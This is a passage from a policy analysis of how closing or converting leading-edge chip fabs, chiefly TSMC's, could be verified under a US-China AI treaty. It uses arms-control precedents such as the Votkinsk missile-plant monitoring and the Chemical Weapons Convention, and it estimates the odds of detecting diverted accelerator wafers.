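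*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests neutral third-party verifiers and ways to share data while preserving privacy. The paper is about whether buyers can trust a chip's hardware, but neutral inspectors would be just as useful at a closed fab. TSMC would find it much easier to admit an engineer from a country without an advanced chip industry than one who might later work for SMIC.

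### Taiwan

The most important fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and most governments do not recognize as a state. Only the US and Russia had to sign the 1997 agreement, and each controlled its own reactors. An agreement to close TSMC's fabs would need the cooperation of Taiwan's government, which may not be able to sign it.

The draft treaty does not solve this problem. It is open to states, and its governing council would initially include only the United States and China. If China signed on Taiwan's behalf, Taiwan's government would almost certainly refuse to cooperate, and if Taiwan joined as a separate state, China would probably refuse to sign. If Taiwan stayed out, the treaty would normally bar members from selling it AI chipmaking machines, but would give them no right to inspect the fabs it already had.

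The IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear sites are a partial precedent. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, but the agency has inspected its sites for decades under an arrangement that also involves the United States. In 1988 Taiwan shut down a research reactor under American pressure, after a scientist revealed its secret weapons work. A similar arrangement for fabs could let Taiwan's authorities accept inspectors without anyone having to decide whether Taiwan is a state.

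This would solve the legal problem but not the political one. Many people in Taiwan believe that its fabs give other countries a reason to defend it. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would give them little reason to close the fabs, and even less to let Chinese officials inspect them. Sealed fabs could still attract an invader, because the machines would be intact. Storing key parts abroad would reduce that danger but would leave Taiwan dependent on whoever held them.

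Under the draft treaty, moving a machine from Taiwan to TSMC's plants in the United States would require Chinese consent. Beijing and many Taiwanese might see such a move as the United States stripping the island of its industry.

### How easy would closure be to verify?

Checking that a declared fab has stopped should be fairly easy, and Barnett and colleagues point to the cost, size and fragility of chip production as reasons. A cheating owner would also have to bring back hundreds of machines and many employees, any one of whom might talk, and then wait three months for the first finished wafer.

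Secret fabs are also less of a threat than secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even if small, simple fabs became good enough to make chips for dangerous AI, they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers that used those chips, so the search for data centers would fail before the search for fabs did.

The main reason for doubt is that a fab's machines and staff can work elsewhere after it closes. Patel and colleagues argue that governments should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, because nobody can control how equipment is used once it is in the country. If that is correct, inspectors could confirm that one fab had closed while its machines helped expand production at another.

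Inspectors at closed fabs would also be unlikely to discover where missing machines had gone. Baker looked at four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the IAEA had learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Governments would probably have to rely on similar tips to find a secret fab.

Staff are harder to track than machines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggest monitoring what they work on. Former ASML engineers have already worked on China's prototype EUV machine. GAO feared something similar from unemployed reactor specialists.

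Governments can't decently lock away a fab's engineers as they can seal its machines. Interviews and whistleblower programs might reveal a secret project that was hiring, and skills would fade over a long closure. Well-paid jobs making permitted chips would probably do more to keep engineers out of a secret fab than a register of where they worked.

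## What verified conversion of a leading-edge fab would require

A converted fab would stop making AI accelerators but keep its engineers and continue making phone and PC chips. Inspectors would find conversion much harder to check than closure, because the machines would still be running and wafers would still be moving through the plant. In one respect, conversion would be easier to arrange than the Siberian shutdowns, because phone and PC makers would have more manufacturing capacity than they have now.

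### What else the lines supply

TSMC's 3-nanometer lines could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that AI would take just under 60 percent of the year's 3-nanometer output. That share includes the central processors and networking chips in AI data centers as well as the accelerators. Most of the rest would go to phones and computers, with phones using 437,000 wafers over the year, a little over a fifth of capacity.

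AI's share of advanced chip production is rising quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer wafers for AI chips in 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to account for 86 percent of 3-nanometer output in 2027. The two estimates cover different processes and different chips, so the increase is less steep than it looks.

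That is partly because phone makers are moving to 2-nanometer chips. Liu reports that they are moving mainly to avoid the crowded 3-nanometer lines. TSMC (2026) reports that the 2-nanometer process grew from 3 percent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8 percent in the third. An agreement that covered only the process used to make the most accelerators could be out of date within a year.

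High-performance computing, which includes PC processors as well as AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, or about $32 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). Other products matter less at the leading edge. Phones brought in 21 percent of revenue, and cars and connected devices 4 percent each. Many car chips come from older lines that a conversion agreement would not need to cover.

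In the Siberian reactors, the same uranium produced both heat and plutonium, so stopping plutonium production meant losing the heat. In a fab, by contrast, phone chips and AI accelerators compete for wafers. If TSMC stopped making AI chips on its 3-nanometer lines, it would free as many as about 100,000 wafers a month. Buyers of phone chips, who were facing price increases of up to 15 percent in late 2026, would probably pay less.

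Memory would become cheaper too. Chiam and colleagues estimate that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so a factory that switched back could make about three times as many bits. They also saw signs that high memory prices would cut phone sales by more than 10 percent in 2026. A government therefore could not plausibly claim that it had to keep making accelerators for years so that people could buy phones.

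### Why conversion is harder to define for a fab

Once converted, the Siberian reactors could not have made much plutonium until their operators reloaded the cores, but a fab needs only new masks to change products. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines mostly made phone and PC chips when they opened in 2023, and three years later they mostly make AI chips without having been rebuilt.

Chiam and colleagues treat a further switch from phone chips to AI chips as an ordinary business decision. They calculate that if phone sales weakened and TSMC reassigned a quarter of its 3-nanometer phone wafers, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. The buyers would still need memory and packaging for these chips.

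Defining exactly what a converted fab may not make is also hard. The 1997 agreement could define the forbidden plutonium by its grade, which a detector can measure, but no equivalent measurement exists for chips. Phone processors contain circuits for running small AI models, and gaming graphics chips do much the same arithmetic as AI accelerators. When the United States tightened its export controls in 2023, the performance limits also covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090.

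The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says it would be feasible to make sure that fabs still producing phone chips made no specialized AI chips, but it doesn't explain how. The table lists rules that negotiators could consider, with assessments inferred from how fabs work.

| Rule for a converted fab | What it would stop or reveal | What it would miss | What it would cost |
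| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A limit on die size | Accelerators made from one or two very large dies | Accelerators assembled from many small dies | Some gaming chips, server processors and network switches |
| Approval of every design | Designs that are plainly accelerators | Permitted chips that also train AI well | Delays, and exposure of customers' secrets |
| Inspection and registration of masks | Use of a design that nobody approved | Masks that arrive secretly between visits | Inspectors or electronic locks inside the fab |
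| No high-bandwidth memory | Nearly all of today's accelerators | Stockpiled memory, and designs that use other kinds | Some supercomputers and network equipment |
| No advanced packaging | Most accelerators, including those made from small dies | Packaging at undeclared plants | Some server and PC processors |
| A coarser process only | All accelerators that need the newest processes | Accelerators made with older processes, such as Huawei's | The newest phone and PC chips |

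A limit on die size would be the easiest rule to check. A phone processor typically measures around 100 square millimeters and a big accelerator die around 800, so an inspector could tell them apart on a finished wafer with a ruler. But designers can split a large chip into several smaller dies. AMD is already building its MI400 accelerator this way, with some dies made on the 3-nanometer process and others on 2-nanometer. If governments limited only die size, other companies would probably split their chips too.

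Mask inspection could use the same difference in size. A big accelerator die nearly fills a mask, whereas a phone chip's mask has room for about eight copies of its die. Inspectors could count the copies without studying the circuits, but they would have to look at the whole mask, because a mask can hold two different chips side by side. After the check, an electronic lock could make each lithography machine reject any mask not on the register.

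Limiting the fab to a coarser process looks like a poor rule. TSMC's 2-, 3- and 5-nanometer processes account for 69 percent of its wafer revenue, so a ban on all three would take away most of what conversion is supposed to preserve. A milder limit would be easy to reverse if the machines stayed. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to support 3-nanometer production, according to AlphaSense, so a fab limited to 5-nanometer chips would still have much of the equipment it needed to make 3-nanometer ones.

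The rules on memory and packaging are the most promising, because they would constrain AI heavily and barely affect phones. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value, and over 90 percent of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method. Inspectors would also have few suppliers to watch.

Both rules have gaps. Buyers other than the four big designers took about 38 percent of the high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, though its quarterly figures are rough. Epoch AI notes that this fits reports of Chinese companies stockpiling the memory ahead of American export controls. Any government that expected a ban could stockpile it too. Packaging is also less concentrated than it looks. Nvidia used another company, Amkor, to package some accelerators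 meant for China, and Intel has its own packaging method. A few accelerators, such as Groq's, work without high-bandwidth memory because they keep their data on the processor itself.

The best combination is probably to close the high-bandwidth memory and accelerator packaging lines, register every mask, and set a limit on die size. Experts would then need to review only the designs that exceeded the limit or needed advanced packaging, instead of every phone chip. They could exempt a large server processor, for instance, if it would be slow at training AI.

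### What worked at Votkinsk

The missile plant at Votkinsk is the closest arms-control precedent for a factory that kept running but had to stop making one product. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, including the SS-20. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. According to the American official history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimeters.

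American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk plant and watched what came out, but could not go inside. A duty officer and three inspectors were on shift at all hours, and inspectors also patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They measured and weighed shipments, and X-rayed railcars to see the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look in. Hafemeister considered these random openings a great deterrent to cheating.

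The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute. In March 1990 Soviet officials, who had not yet agreed that the system was ready for use, moved three missiles out of the American compound without letting the inspectors scan them. The inspectors had one of the canisters opened instead, and the US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both governments spent five days at the plant working out new procedures, and the machine was in use by the end of the month. During the few weeks without their best instrument, the inspectors still had a tape measure and the right to open a canister.

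This monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, when the inspection rights expired. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under the START treaty on long-range weapons, which did not allow X-rays, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* (2007). They recorded a unique identifier on each missile instead.

Permanent inspection posts at fabs would be affordable. Hafemeister estimates that a site with about 30 inspectors costs $10 million a year, so posts at 20 fabs would cost $200 million a year. Prices have risen since that estimate, but even double that total would be less than 1 percent of TSMC's revenue in one quarter.

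Inspectors would learn much less from measuring shipments at the gate than they did at Votkinsk, because a carrier of accelerator wafers is the same size and weight as a carrier of phone wafers. The gate is also busier, since a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month sends out about 2,000 carriers. Inspectors could also see half-made wafers leave and return for legitimate reasons, since, according to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC has been moving certain steps of its 3-nanometer production to other fabs to free capacity.

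Random opening would work well at a fab if inspectors could do it far more than eight times a year. Giving every permitted item its own identity would also work well, which at a fab would mean identifying each mask and each wafer carrier. The ban on entering the plant would not work, because inspectors need to see the masks.

Inspections might also have to be reciprocal. The United States had no plant still making missiles similar to the banned ones, so it let Soviet inspectors set up at a former rocket-motor plant in Utah. China might similarly ask to station inspectors at fabs in Arizona and Texas in return for allowing American inspectors at its own.

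### The chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most detailed rules for converting weapons plants. It requires governments to destroy them but allows conversion to civilian use in exceptional cases. The terms are in OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections:

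- The government must explain how it will keep the plant from becoming a standby weapons factory.
- It must destroy all equipment that is specialized for making weapons, and remove any special features of the buildings.
- The plant may not make, process or use the most dangerous listed chemicals. It may make other highly toxic chemicals only with permission.
- The government had to complete conversion within six years of the convention taking effect, though states that joined later got a later deadline.
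- For ten years after conversion, inspectors may enter any part of the plant at any time, observe everything and take samples. The convention's executive council then decides what further checks to make.

The convention set strict rules for plants whose conversion was in doubt. A government could use a former weapons plant for civilian work while it waited for approval if it certified that the specialized equipment was out of action. Otherwise it had to stop all activity at once and close the plant within 90 days. If the two sides could not agree on how to verify a conversion, inspectors would stay at the plant and monitor it continuously. Delay therefore led to closure or more inspection, whereas the Siberian reactors kept running whenever the work fell behind.

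The requirement to destroy specialized equipment is the hardest of these rules to apply to fabs. A nerve-agent plant has machinery that a fertilizer factory does not need, but almost everything in a leading-edge logic fab is useful for making both phone and AI chips. Owners could destroy the accelerator masks, but anyone with the design files could have new ones made. The most specialized equipment is in the memory and packaging plants, which is another reason to concentrate on those.

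The convention also sets a test for plants that governments temporarily converted to destroy chemical weapons. Restarting weapons production at one of these plants must take at least as long as at a plant that was closed and under maintenance. A converted logic fab would fail this test because it could finish accelerator wafers about two weeks sooner than a carefully sealed fab.

The result is better if the test covers accelerators instead of logic wafers. If owners had dismantled the high-bandwidth memory and packaging lines, a converted fab could still finish plenty of processor dies, but most of them would not be useful until someone rebuilt those lines. Nobody has published an estimate of how long that wait would be. It would probably be much longer than two weeks, though stockpiled memory would shorten it.

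Inspectors' right to go anywhere at any time would also work well at a converted fab, although a running fab has more secrets to protect than a closed one. Managed access could help too. For instance, an instrument could show inspectors only the spacing between dies on a wafer or mask.

### Finding 1,000 diverted wafers

Suppose a converted plant starts 50,000 wafers a month, and its owner secretly uses 2 percent of them for accelerators. That is 1,000 wafers a month, which fit in 40 carriers of 25. At about 60 large dies per wafer, the owner gets 60,000 dies a month, of which 36,000 are usable if 60 percent work.

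The number of finished accelerators would be lower, because many new designs use two or more dies. Chiam and colleagues' figures for reassigned phone wafers imply that 1,000 wafers would make about 6,400 Rubins or 14,000 TPUs. They don't show the calculation, and they may have set aside some wafers for the other chips in a server. Even at the lower rate, the owner would have about 77,000 accelerators after a year, enough for several clusters that could each train a near-frontier model.

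Several of the obvious checks would miss this:

- **Electricity and cooling.** The fab runs at full load whichever chips it makes.
- **Weighing and measuring at the gate.** The wafers are identical from the outside.
- **Comparing output with capacity.** A plant's yield can easily vary by more than 2 percent. Rated capacity is not exact either, since analysts expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometer lines at over 100 percent of theirs in late 2026.

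Counting wafers would help more. If inspectors recorded every blank wafer that came in and every finished wafer that went out, the owner would have to explain 1,000 missing wafers a month. The simplest excuse would be that they were defective. Inspectors could then ask to see every scrapped wafer. The owner would have to produce 1,000 convincing rejects, printed with the permitted pattern, which would use another 2 percent of the plant's capacity.

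Random sampling would probably work best. The formula for the plutonium cans gives the chance of finding at least one forbidden wafer among *n*:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If 2 percent of wafers are forbidden, a random sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one. The chance is 87 percent for 100 wafers and 95 percent for 150. Inspectors would also have several chances to find one before the owner had any finished chips. With three months of production in the line, the plant holds 150,000 wafers at a time, of which 1,000 are forbidden after one month of diversion, 2,000 after two and 3,000 after three. Inspectors who examined 50 random wafers at the end of each month would have an 87 percent chance of finding a forbidden one before the first batch was complete. With 100 wafers a month, the chance would be 98 percent.

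These figures assume that inspectors can pick any wafer in the building and that the pattern is already visible. A wafer that has just entered the line may still be blank, so the actual chance of detection is slightly lower. It would be far lower if the owner could steer inspectors away from certain carriers or move those carriers to a neighboring building for the day of the inspection.

Sampling is much less likely to catch a small, one-time diversion. If the owner slipped in a single batch of 360 wafers, enough for one 13,000-accelerator cluster, three monthly samples of 50 would have a 30 percent chance of catching any of them, and three samples of 100 would have a 51 percent chance. The mask register would be a better defense, because the owner needs a full set of accelerator masks whether the batch is large or small. An owner who defeated the locks on the lithography machines would still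 have to get past the packaging and memory controls.

Suppose the 36,000 dies from a month of steady diversion went into two-die accelerators with eight stacks of memory each, as in Nvidia's Blackwell. The owner would need 144,000 stacks a month, or over 1.7 million a year. With production stopped at all three memory makers, the stacks could come only from a stockpile or a secret factory, so an audit of memory stocks before the ban took effect would be very useful. Inspectors would also have some time to act on a tip, because Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers normally package an accelerator about eight weeks after making its logic dies.

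### Who would pay, and for what

The United States paid for two coal plants because Russia would not close its reactors without another source of heat, and those plants could not make plutonium. Paying for replacement fabs would make much less sense, because a new leading-edge fab can make accelerators and would itself need inspection.

Governments might still want to close some fabs completely so that they have fewer to monitor. They could probably do this without building new ones. If AI takes almost 60 percent of 3-nanometer output, TSMC could close half of its 3-nanometer capacity, convert the other half, and still make as many phone and PC chips as before. It would have less capacity to spare if phone makers' 2-nanometer lines closed as well.

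If all of TSMC's fabs closed, its rivals could not quickly replace them. TSMC had 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). New capacity is also slow and expensive to add. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona fab but doesn't expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027, and its capital budget for 2026 alone is $60 billion to $64 billion.

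The main cost of conversion would be the owners' lost sales. High-performance computing brought TSMC about $32 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At the company's overall operating margin of 58.7 percent, that is roughly $19 billion in profit in a single quarter, about 20 times the entire $926 million American commitment in Siberia. TSMC would not lose all of it, because some of those chips are for ordinary computers and it could sell the freed capacity to other customers. But Chiam and colleagues describe the phone and PC markets as saturated, so many machines would probably stand idle. Inspectors should seal them, since spare machines would make diversion easier.

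Governments may decide not to compensate owners in full. They often ban profitable products without doing so, and chipmakers knew the risks of depending on one kind of customer. But a company that loses most of its profit overnight has a strong reason to lobby against the agreement or cheat, so some payment would probably be worthwhile. Governments could pay monthly, after inspectors had confirmed that the fab was following the rules. They could then stop paying if it broke them, whereas funding a power plant gives the donor no further influence once the plant is running.

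Fab workers would lose less than the reactor workers in Siberia did, because a logic fab making phone chips needs much the same technicians as one making accelerators. The greatest losses would be at packaging and memory plants, and at any logic lines without new customers. American job programs did little for the workers at Seversk, so it would be wise to offer high-bandwidth memory workers jobs in ordinary memory production before their lines close.

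### A fixed date or a conditional one

The strongest reason to set a fixed date is that chips accumulate quickly. Suppose 60 percent of the example plant's wafers were going to accelerators before conversion. Each month of delay would then produce 30,000 accelerator wafers, yielding about 1.1 million good dies. At one die per accelerator, that would add 5 percent to the world's stock of accelerators. Two months of delay at this one plant would add about 10 percent, whereas all the years of delay in Siberia added about 8 percent to Russia's weapons stockpile.

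If the closure date depends on conditions, owners can also delay closure by finding another condition that hasn't been met. Minatom refused even to run its reactors less in summer, although it had no buyer for their plutonium. Chipmakers with more orders than they can fill would have a far stronger motive to stall.

The 1997 agreement set a fixed date for converting the reactors, and Russia missed it by years. The governments had promised the conversion before anyone had licensed a fuel for it. A date for converting fabs could fail in the same way if it came before inspectors had a mask register or working locks for the machines. Neither the United States nor China would want to stop first, so each would probably insist that its deadline depend on the other's compliance.

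These arguments apply to different steps, so an agreement could treat the steps differently. Owners could stop starting accelerator wafers on a fixed date, which requires no new technology and would not affect phone buyers. The date would be void only if the other side failed to stop as well. The agreement could let owners keep making phone chips only on lines that were ready for inspection. Any line that was not ready by the deadline would stay sealed until it was, as the chemical weapons rules require for plants with working weapons equipment.

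Owners would then want the inspectors to be ready as soon as possible. If the inspectors were late, phone chips could run short. Wafers already in the line would keep finished chips coming for up to three months, and governments could reduce the risk further by converting a few lines at a time before the deadline. If the inspectors were still not ready after that, governments would come under heavy pressure to let the fabs reopen without them.
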